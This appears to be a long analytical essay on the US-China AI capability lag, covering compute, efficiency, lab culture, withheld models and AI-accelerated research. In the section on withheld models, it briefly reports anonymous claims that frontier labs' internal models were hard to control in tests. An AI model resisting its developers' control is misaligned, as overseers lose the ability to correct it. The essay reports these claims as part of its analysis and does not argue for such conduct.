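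Putting the essay's own inputs into the lag formula gives a fairer comparison. The compute ratio is 8, or at most 16. The higher figure assumes that China uses half its compute to serve customers while American labs use nearly all of theirs for training, and it is too high because American labs use a smaller share than that. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the expected lag is 6 to 9 months, almost exactly what Azhar and Petrovic observed. If it grows 15-fold, the expected lag is 9 to 12 months, and Chinese labs would have to be 1.3 to 4 times as efficient as American ones to explain the shorter observed lag. That is possible, but distillation or uncounted chips could also explain it.

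Leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as American ones, according to *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026). This doesn't necessarily mean Chinese labs are more efficient. If a Chinese model costs a tenth as much to train as the best American model of the same date but is about seven months behind it, the two labs could be equally efficient.

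The evidence for Chinese efficiency is better for running models. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had made the attention calculation about ten times less complex because they had less compute. Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, finds that Chinese models are good enough for about three-quarters of the engineering work it tracks and cost a fifth as much as American ones. Running models with less compute also frees chips for research. If a lab that uses half its chips for customers halves the compute each answer needs, it has 1.5 times as much left for training. At the central growth rates, this would shorten the lag by little more than a month, and by less if lower prices attract more customers.

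### Does it take compute to find better methods?

Anthropic argues that labs can't substitute better methods for compute, because finding those methods takes compute too. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute". A lab with more chips runs more experiments, finds more improvements, and applies them to a larger training run. If this is right, China's disadvantage in chips should gradually lead to a disadvantage in methods.

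AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about China's supply of talent. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best people alive, would speed up AI progress only 25-fold, because they would have to share the same chips. It concludes that two to four times as much talent would hardly matter. That conclusion seems too strong even on the model's own numbers. If the relationship followed a single power law, four times the talent would speed up progress about 1.9-fold.

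*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on how much compute an invention takes. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The inventors of the Transformer used eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 1/250,000 of what V4 Pro's pre-training took. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, could still have developed about half of the 36.

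Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods in rival countries. The number of operations needed to develop a new method is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and he projects that the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. But a Chinese developer with 130,000 B300 equivalents can do as much arithmetic as more than 300,000 H100s, so it could run over 300 such projects at once if it used its chips for nothing else.

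However, published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the paper that introduces an idea often doesn't show that it works at full size. If a lab had to try 20 ideas at the same scale to find a good one, a 2028 innovation would take 20,000 H100s, about 6% of that developer's capacity. Barnett's list also excludes post-training and everything kept secret by closed labs, which may do the research that uses the most compute. The study is good evidence that Chinese labs have enough chips to invent important methods, as DeepSeek has repeatedly done, but it can't show that they invent as many as a lab with ten times the compute.

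If Anthropic's mechanism were strong, American labs should already use their compute more efficiently than Chinese ones. The MIT estimates for individual developers show no such pattern, though they are imprecise and end in March 2025. This is probably because labs learn from one another. An American lab may find more improvements, but it gains a lasting advantage only from those that others fail to copy or rediscover.

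### Do better methods pay off only at scale?

Chinese labs could know every American method and still benefit less, if some methods save more compute in larger runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes capability as a straight line:

capability = k log F + b

where F is training compute. A method that raises b is worth the same factor to every lab. One that raises the slope k is worth more to a lab with more compute, and the lag formula ignores this.

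Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and this benefit didn't seem to depend on scale. The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

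Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the larger training runs of 2023 and accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold since LSTMs. Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The team infers that companies with large computing budgets have gained more from better algorithms than companies with small ones.

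Epoch AI notes that the numbers are extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ operations. The total fell from 6,930 in Gundlach and colleagues' conference version to 3,360 in a later revision, although the share from the two scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the question as settled and rejects the assumption that better methods help equally at every scale. Epoch AI is more cautious, partly because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data would explain that improvement more easily. The experiments didn't test the effect of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that data mattered more than changes to the model between 2019 and 2025.

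Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence about the present gap between the countries. Chinese labs have used Transformers and Chinchilla scaling for years, at scales far beyond 2023's typical runs. Their models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, but so does that of American models, so these shared methods don't help either side gain on the other. The result would matter for the gap if the newest methods also needed large scale. If a lab with a tenth of the compute got only half of each year's tenfold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, the predicted lag would rise from seven months to ten. Nobody has measured how much the gains from recent methods, including reinforcement learning, depend on scale.

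A lab with few chips might also discard a good method, because one whose benefits grow with scale may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the existing method. A richer lab can run the large test that reveals the method's value. If the poorer lab learns of the result, it can then adopt the method without repeating the whole search.

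## Does organisational culture explain what chips and money do not?

In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's best language model was probably ahead of ByteDance's, although ByteDance had an estimated ten times as much compute. Chips alone therefore don't decide which lab does best, and Lambert thinks organisational culture accounts for part of the difference. He may well be right, but most of the evidence comes from short visits and from stories people told after a lab had succeeded or failed. Much of what observers call culture may also be a team's shared tacit knowledge, which would make it a form of proprietary knowledge.

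### What to measure

Nobody can test the effect of culture without saying which habits the word covers. At an AI lab, an outsider with enough access could observe at least these:

| Part of a lab's culture | What an observer could count |
|---|---|
| Who does the core work | Experience of the people who train the flagship model, and how many are students |
| How the lab chooses research bets | Share of compute for experiments, and who can start or stop one |
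| How it shares credit and pay | Ratio of the highest pay to the median, and whose names appear on papers |
| How long people stay | Share of a model's contributors still at the lab a year later |
| How it divides research from product work | Share of staff and chips committed to customers |

Job advertisements give some idea of who does the core work. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compared technical jobs at six Chinese companies with those at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. On average, the American labs asked for 5.5 years of experience and the Chinese companies for 1.6.

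Part of this gap exists because the researchers counted Chinese campus-recruitment advertisements as asking for no experience. The Chinese average was 3.4 years among advertisements that gave a figure. Judging by the two averages, the researchers counted about half of the Chinese advertisements in the comparison as zero.

Government policy also contributes. Chinese officials urge universities to find jobs for graduates through campus recruitment, while an American company that openly preferred recent graduates might break the law. A real difference of about two years remains, but it concerns the people a lab wants to hire, who may not make its important decisions.

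### Lambert's account

Lambert toured most of the leading Chinese labs in late April 2026 and reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that many of their core contributors were still students. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships and that people worry interns at Google will be kept away from the real work on Gemini. Building a language model requires people to learn a huge amount about recent research and their company's own systems. Lambert thinks students do this well because they have few fixed ideas about what should work.

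Lambert's main argument is that researchers' concern for credit can hold a model back. Good ideas don't always work well together, so a lab sometimes has to leave one out to improve the model as a whole, and a researcher whose reputation depends on that idea has a reason to fight for it. Lambert had heard that an American lab might need to pay off a top researcher to stop complaints about an idea left out of the final model. He found Chinese researchers more willing to do unglamorous work and less concerned about whose work the lab used, and he thinks even a small difference of this kind could make a model noticeably better. But when he repeated the payoff anecdote to Shao, he said stories like it were mostly storytelling devices.

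In the same interview, Lambert said these habits suit labs that follow others. Once an American company has shown something is possible, a Chinese lab can concentrate on doing it well and cheaply. He expects OpenAI to keep inventing more new kinds of model than Chinese labs. Some Chinese AI leaders agree. One told a reporter that Chinese labs were experts at getting the most out of few chips but lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next paradigm, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The same culture could therefore help Chinese labs stay only a few months behind but make it harder for them to take the lead.

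Lambert also noticed that Chinese labs prefer to build things in-house. American labs reportedly pay more than $10 million for a single training environment, a set of tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. Researchers in China told him that the data they could buy was relatively poor, so they often built environments themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba can also use their own data-labelling teams. Lambert sees this as part of a wider wish among Chinese companies to own their technology, but any company with good engineers, less money and poor suppliers might do the same.

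The labs all wanted more Nvidia chips, and Lambert thought they would obviously buy more if they could, though they spoke well of Huawei's chips for running models. *A big lesson of my China visit*, written for Understanding AI by another member of the group, puts the shortage of compute in its headline.

### Other accounts of the same trip

Lambert's companions confirmed much of what he saw. Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, says internships last one or two years and come with full access to data and compute. Universities don't have enough chips for their best students, so professors lend these students to the labs, which let them publish. White writes in *Eight Days in China* that the average researcher was about 25 and that one lab had secondary-school students on its team.

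The accounts differ on how hard people work. White reports a typical day from 10 or 11 in the morning until 7 in the evening, and saw perhaps six engineers at one lab on a holiday weekend. White calls it a myth that Chinese researchers win by working longer hours. Xu describes people who worked overtime during a national holiday and had probably slept on cots in the office hallway. Both could be true of different labs, so neither is a good basis for generalising.

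The travellers interpreted even the same remarks differently. Researchers at several labs defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could replace them. Xu thought they were full of wonder at the possibility, while Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, thought it was a safe answer to give Westerners who might write it down. In *Mandate of AI*, Wang argues that the Chinese state decides what AI is for and leaves companies to build it, so researchers have little reason to discuss its social effects in public. Wang calls the explanation based on engineers' temperament "culturally essentialist".

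Lambert partly accepted this point. He had originally attributed the researchers' silence on social questions to humility, but on 7 May he edited his essay to give more weight to the system they grew up in. If political caution explains their silence, then that silence is weak evidence about whether they argue over credit at work.

The visits were also short and carefully managed. Lambert went to five companies and a university in 36 hours. He told Shao that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings, and more at Alibaba. Another traveller warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the group met only a few people at each company, all trying to make a good impression. The Beijing News quoted an unnamed source who called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

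A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs commented on Interconnects that tribalism between Chinese labs was real, but that people might not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Nobody can check who wrote this, but White similarly heard that two teams at one company refused to share intermediate results. The travellers also attended many of the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had visited separately.

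### ByteDance and DeepSeek

Comparing labs within one country is more useful than comparing labs across the two, because labs in the same country face the same export rules. White visited DeepSeek and ByteDance's Seed. DeepSeek had about 300 people, fewer than ten of them on the business side, and its founder made the final decisions. Seed was larger and more specialised, and felt like a mature company. White judged Seed's language model competitive but behind the best from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

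ByteDance's tenfold advantage in compute should have put it about seven months ahead of DeepSeek at the growth rates Epoch AI considers most likely, if both labs used equally good methods and devoted the same share of their chips to language models. DeepSeek's culture could explain why ByteDance didn't get that lead, because a small team with few customers and one decision-maker can put most of its effort into a single model.

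But the two companies also make different products. Seed works on video, images, speech and scientific models, and White thought it clearly led in video generation. ByteDance also has to serve Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. If ByteDance uses 20% of its compute to develop language models and DeepSeek uses 80%, ByteDance's tenfold compute advantage falls to 2.5-fold, and its expected lead falls to less than three months.

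Data may account for some of the rest. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, says Seed decided against distillation even though it was the easiest way to produce a strong model within months (吕, 2026, *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*). US agencies have accused DeepSeek and other companies, but not ByteDance, of distilling American models, so DeepSeek may have had help that Seed refused. However, Anthropic detected little copying by DeepSeek, and a company that is behind has an obvious reason to say its principles held it back.

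The ranking is also uncertain. ByteDance had the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, a month before DeepSeek released V4. Starting dates probably explain little, because DeepSeek and ByteDance's Seed both date from 2023.

A change inside one company might reveal more about the effect of culture. ByteDance's Seed reportedly completed another reorganisation of its foundation-model division in August 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). But if Seed's next models improve, the reason could be the planned model's size, reported as 5 trillion parameters, rather than the reorganisation.

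### Meta and Anthropic

Meta has outspent Anthropic, yet its Llama models lost their standing while Anthropic's became some of the best in the world. Lambert told Shao that people described Llama 4's development as a "Game-of-Thrones" environment, in which vice-presidents competed for influence by showing that their own contributions raised benchmark scores. This fits his argument about credit, because each team can improve its own part and still leave the company with a worse model.

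The difference between Anthropic and Meta has other explanations besides culture. Anthropic sells coding tools, so its customers show it where its models fail, and its revenue depends on fixing those failures. Meta gave Llama away and made its money from advertising. It also needed many of its chips to choose posts and adverts for its users. Anthropic is younger than Meta, but its founders brought experience from working on large language models at OpenAI.

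Meta responded to Llama 4 by setting up a new superintelligence lab and hiring heavily from competitors. This changed its leadership, staff and budget at about the same time, so even if Meta recovered dramatically, we could not tell whether a better culture was the cause.

### Judging a culture by its results

Lambert blames internal rivalry and hierarchy for Meta's failure. Yet White calls the rivalry between the two Chinese teams that wouldn't share their results "constructive", and describes DeepSeek, which is widely admired, as very much top-down. One founder with good judgement plausibly works better than a dozen competing vice-presidents, but it is easy to think of such distinctions after seeing which models turned out well.

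Successful Chinese labs don't share much of a culture either. Moonshot names its meeting rooms after rock bands, while Z.ai has a showroom for important visitors. Within about a month of each other, both produced what was then the strongest Chinese model. Wu and colleagues found that Z.ai's sales and marketing vacancies were mostly for selling to businesses, while Moonshot's were mostly for marketing. Only one of DeepSeek's 47 vacancies was in sales. Afra Wang found some labs open and trusting and others guarded, and thought one felt like a state-owned enterprise.

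On these points, Chinese labs seem to differ from one another about as much as they differ, as a group, from American labs. However, all the American labs in the comparison asked for far more experience. Company-wide culture also can't explain the 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same lab, though differences between teams might explain part of it.

Some of these habits are responses to the chip shortage. One Chinese lab told Lambert how long a pre-training run had taken, and he was astonished that it had risked so much time on one attempt, but a lab without a large enough cluster has little choice. Xu reports that some labs use 60% of their chips for research, 20% for pre-training and 20% for post-training, because they don't have enough chips for many failed runs. Final training runs also took only a small part of OpenAI's research compute, so Chinese labs may not be unusual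 in putting experiments first.

According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs had restructured around the chip shortage by July and were treating it as a condition to manage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the labs' focus on efficiency and adoption partly to industry constraints and partly to government policy. To the extent that the shortage produced these habits, culture is one way hardware affects results, and researchers shouldn't count the same effect under both culture and hardware.

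### Culture or tacit knowledge?

People at other Chinese labs told Lambert that they admired DeepSeek's "research taste". The phrase could refer to knowledge, if DeepSeek's researchers can tell in advance which experiments will work, or to culture, if they drop a senior colleague's idea as soon as a test goes badly. Either would reduce wasted compute, and an outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell which one did.

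Culture can also determine what a team learns. According to 吕, Zhu objects to distillation mainly because it hides useful feedback. A lab that adds trillions of tokens of distilled data in post-training may get a better model quickly, but it can no longer tell how good its pre-training was or which of its methods worked. If Zhu is right, a lab that avoids this shortcut will gradually acquire know-how that its competitors lack.

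Zhu gave a similar reason for ByteDance's own position. At an awards ceremony for student researchers, he admitted that Seed was still well behind the leading labs, according to Eastmoney's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026). He said those labs had started earlier and had more research insight and engineering experience, as well as ample resources. If he is right, part of the American lead is experience that ByteDance, one of the richest companies in Chinese AI, hasn't been able to buy.

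Students in their early twenties can do core work at Chinese labs, so long experience can't be essential for everyone. Xu was told that labs put little value on a track record because the field changes so quickly. But White found that most engineers had learned on the job to build reinforcement-learning systems and optimise code for chips, often without having studied the subject. A student can learn these things quickly only if colleagues already know them and the lab has working systems to practise on, so the experience belongs to the team even if many of its members are new.

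Some of this knowledge is of little use to other labs. Lambert told Shao that Chinese labs test DeepSeek's published innovations and sometimes find that these don't improve their own models. A design that works for one lab may depend on its chips, its training data and how it plans to serve users. Another lab still needs the skill to adapt a design that DeepSeek has published.

Culture is hard to separate from proprietary knowledge. If DeepSeek's or Anthropic's advantage lies in what a team has learned to do together, the labs do differ in proprietary knowledge. Raschka's claim would be easier to defend if he limited it to techniques that a researcher can explain to a new employer, but it would then leave out the knowledge that rivals find hardest to copy.

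### How to test the effect

Researchers could measure culture by surveying staff at a dozen labs about experience, pay, credit and the choice of experiments, before anyone knows how each lab's next model will perform. A year later, they could compare the new models' performance with what each lab's compute and release dates would predict. With only 12 labs, the correlation between a culture score and performance would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could detect a strong effect but would probably miss a modest one.

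Researchers could also compare a lab's results before and after a reorganisation. But labs often reorganise after a model disappoints, and the next one might have been better anyway. New leaders also tend to arrive with new staff and more chips, so researchers would need records of both.

An experiment inside one large lab would give a clearer answer. The lab could give 20 teams the same code, data, chips and research problem, then randomly choose half to earn bonuses for their own contributions and half to earn them only for improvements to the combined model. Random assignment would spread skill and experience roughly evenly between the two groups, so a consistent difference in results would be due to the bonus rules. The experiment would show the effect of only one part of culture, and the lab would have little reason to publish what it found.

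Researchers could estimate the value of tacit knowledge by comparing teams that move to a new employer together with individuals who move alone. If the teams kept more of their advantage than equally able individuals, with similar chips and under different management, shared know-how would probably be the reason. If both groups lost their advantage, it probably came from something they left behind, which could be the old lab's culture or its code and data.

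## Will know-how still spread if the best models are withheld and AI does the research?

In 2026 American labs began keeping some of their best models to themselves and using them to build the next ones. Taken literally, Raschka's forecast has already failed, because a model that only one lab has is a technology its rivals lack. The forecast could still be right in substance if rivals catch up before the advantage grows. Public tests show no sign yet that Chinese labs are falling further behind, but those tests don't cover the withheld models.

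### Which models are the labs withholding?

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026. In April the company released it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. On 9 June the company announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Rivals therefore had to wait at least 15 weeks longer than Anthropic's staff to train on such a model's answers, unless a partner gave them access.

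Other American labs have also delayed or restricted models. In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later the company promised a broad release but limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, according to Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026).

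Some models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company said it often trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6.

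*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who said that by November both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and struggled to control them in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement, but there is public evidence too, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

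On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its existing models are still on sale.

A long pause in American releases would make the usual measure of the lag misleading. Chinese models would appear to catch up within about four to eight months, even if the gap to the best internal models was growing. Amodei wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He may have had internal models in mind, since that range is longer than the measured lag, but he didn't explain how he arrived at it.

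### Does AI speed up AI research?

A withheld model matters most if it helps its owner improve faster. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at twice the earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

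The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things that would help its rivals, though it may have redacted too much out of caution.

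By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

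These statements conflict less than they seem to. If coding takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the project takes only 16% less time. Researchers would notice a big change in their daily work even though the lab progressed only slightly faster. Google also has a motive for each statement, since it wants to reassure regulators in a safety report and impress customers in an interview. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its staff use coding agents, likewise found that the agents' performance was uneven.

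### How a speed-up would change the lag

Suppose Chinese models are six months behind when American labs begin to improve twice as fast. After a year, the American labs have made as much progress as they used to make in 24 months. If the Chinese labs have made only 12 months' worth at the old pace, the gap has grown from six months' worth of progress to 18. The American labs covered that distance in their last nine months, so the lag has grown from six months to nine. The table gives the lag in months for three cases.

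| Pace of Chinese labs | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also doubles | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Rises by half | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Doesn't change | 6 | 9 | 15 |

With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the lag in the last case would be about 8 months after one year and 11 months after two. An American speed-up lengthens the lag only if Chinese labs miss out on much of it.

So far, Chinese labs don't seem to have missed out on the speed-up. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If American labs alone had doubled their pace since then, Chinese labs' lag should have grown by about three months by autumn 2026. Yet UK AISI's tests in July and December showed a shorter lag in hacking than for most of 2025. Chinese labs may have sped up too, or much of the American gain may be in models that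 outsiders can't test. The second explanation is possible because METR reviewed results from unreleased models. Other American labs may also have gained less than Anthropic.

Chinese labs already use their own models to build better ones, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to produce training data for V3. Moonshot's K3 is also good at writing low-level code for AI chips, work that AI can take over from a lab's engineers. Because K3's weights are public, other Chinese labs can use it for this. These examples don't show how much time the labs save, so we can't compare them with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

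Anthropic adds that Chinese labs use American models as research tools, and it lists continued access to them as one reason China might reach near-parity by 2028. Withholding the best models would therefore affect Chinese labs even without distillation. For example, an engineer in Beijing who debugs training code with Claude would have to use an older version while Anthropic's engineers used the new one.

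### What happens to each channel?

If American labs withhold a model, rivals can't train their own models on its answers. Rivals may still learn that a method works, which was the most useful thing OpenAI gave away with o1. Every lab learned from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a language model could do such mathematics, without seeing the model's reasoning or having access to the model.

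Mills reports that some people in the industry want companies to sell products for science, mathematics and business that rely on the strongest models without giving customers direct access to them. A company could then earn money from a model while revealing far less about it. A finished proof or a repaired program still gives a rival some information, but the rival can't choose the questions, so it can't collect thousands of examples of whichever skill its own model lacks.

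Researchers who change jobs might also pass on less know-how. When agents write the code and run the experiments, a researcher who leaves has done less of the work personally and can't take the agents along. But good agents also make a short description of a method more useful. ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia blamed part of his company's lag on a lack of engineering experience. If agents can supply that experience, a lab may be able to rebuild a method even if its new employee remembers only that it worked. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how good the rival lab's own agents are, and a Chinese lab six months behind has fairly good ones.

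Automation also makes stealing a model more rewarding, because its weights contain the results of all the methods and data that went into it. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously, since better protection for its weights was one of the two main reasons Amodei gave for delaying the company's next training run.

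If AI does the research, American labs would benefit most from having more chips. Human researchers are scarce everywhere, but a lab can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, so a lab with ten times the compute can have ten times the research staff. In AI Futures Project's model, ten times as many researchers would speed up progress about threefold, if the relationship follows a single power law. A lab with fewer chips would also have less compute for its agents' experiments, so its real disadvantage would be larger. Anthropic's argument that compute produces better methods would then be stronger than it is today. A lab could end up with technology that its rivals lack, contrary to Raschka's forecast, but the cause would be the difference in hardware that he emphasised.

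### Can a lab keep its best model to itself?

A company that withholds its best model must fund it by selling weaker ones. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its new shareholders will presumably want revenue to grow. If Anthropic released nothing new for half a year, Chinese open-weight models might match what it sells, at a much lower price.

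Investors didn't seem worried at first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pause. One day's trading is weak evidence of what shareholders would tolerate for a year, but it is a reason not to assume that the market will force labs to release every model. Some employees at the frontier labs, however, told Mills they feared their executives would put profits ahead of safety.

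Secrecy can also slow a lab's own research. AI Futures Project argues that companies learn one another's methods by questioning new recruits, reading publications and using rivals' models. A government could put researchers on a secure base without telephones, but many would quit and progress would slow. The forecasters therefore expected leaks to continue through 2027 and 2028, even with much better security.

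### Do American delays help Chinese labs catch up?

Anthropic's pause on releases doesn't slow its research, but the company also delayed the start of its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

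Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His group, AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues during it, though he says the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished another pre-training run and would have used its chips for post-training anyway.

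The shorter waiting period could matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout, full automation of AI research would come two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work four weeks later. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which in the same model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. A delay that long could erase much of the American lead if Chinese labs didn't also slow down.

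People in both China and the United States recognise the problem with slowing down alone. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai summarised a report proposing that frontier labs pause only if labs in several countries stop together, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he puts more weight on an international agreement.

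### Forecasts of the lag

| Forecast | Made in | Condition | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | China pools most of its AI chips in one project | 3–6 months through 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | US enforces its chip controls poorly | Small in 2027, near zero by 2030 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | US closes chip loopholes and stops distillation | 12–24 months in 2028, and growing |
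| Anthropic | May 2026 | US doesn't act, or loosens the controls | A few months in 2028 |

AI Futures Project's first forecast has held up fairly well, but not for the reasons the group gave. The measured lag in 2026 was four to eight months. The group predicted that China would start pooling its chips that year, but they are still spread across many companies. It also expected China to steal both methods and finished weights and still not quite catch up. It expected a strong American lead until 2035 or later if the United States strictly enforced its controls.

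Anthropic's higher forecast relies on its argument that compute also produces better methods. If its conditions are met, the company expects China to take until 2029 or 2030 to match the American models of 2028. The US government has since acted on one of those conditions with its rule on foreign data centres, issued six months after Anthropic's policy paper, but smuggling and distillation continue.

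The lag formula for methods that arrive late can be used to test this forecast. According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its restrictions. The table is based on that ratio and on the assumption that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag from compute alone | Delay in methods needed for a 12-month lag | Delay needed for a 24-month lag |
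|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 11 months | 3 months | 33 months |
| 10× | 7 months | 8 months | 28 months |

A lag of 12 months is plausible, since it would require American methods to take between three and eight months to reach Chinese labs, and the method behind o1 took about four. A lag of 24 months would require American labs to keep their methods secret for more than two years, which they haven't done with any major method. A speed-up that Chinese labs didn't share could replace some of this secrecy, but even a doubled American pace would produce a lag of only 15 months after two years. Anthropic's upper figure therefore requires several developments to favor American labs at once, and the company was using it to argue for policies that would help make it happen.

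Forecasts that a lab can't recover deserve caution too. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". By the end of September Google had Gemini 4 Argon. DeepMind's recovery shows how quickly a confident forecast about this industry can go out of date, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot could do the same, because DeepMind had access to far more chips than any Chinese lab.
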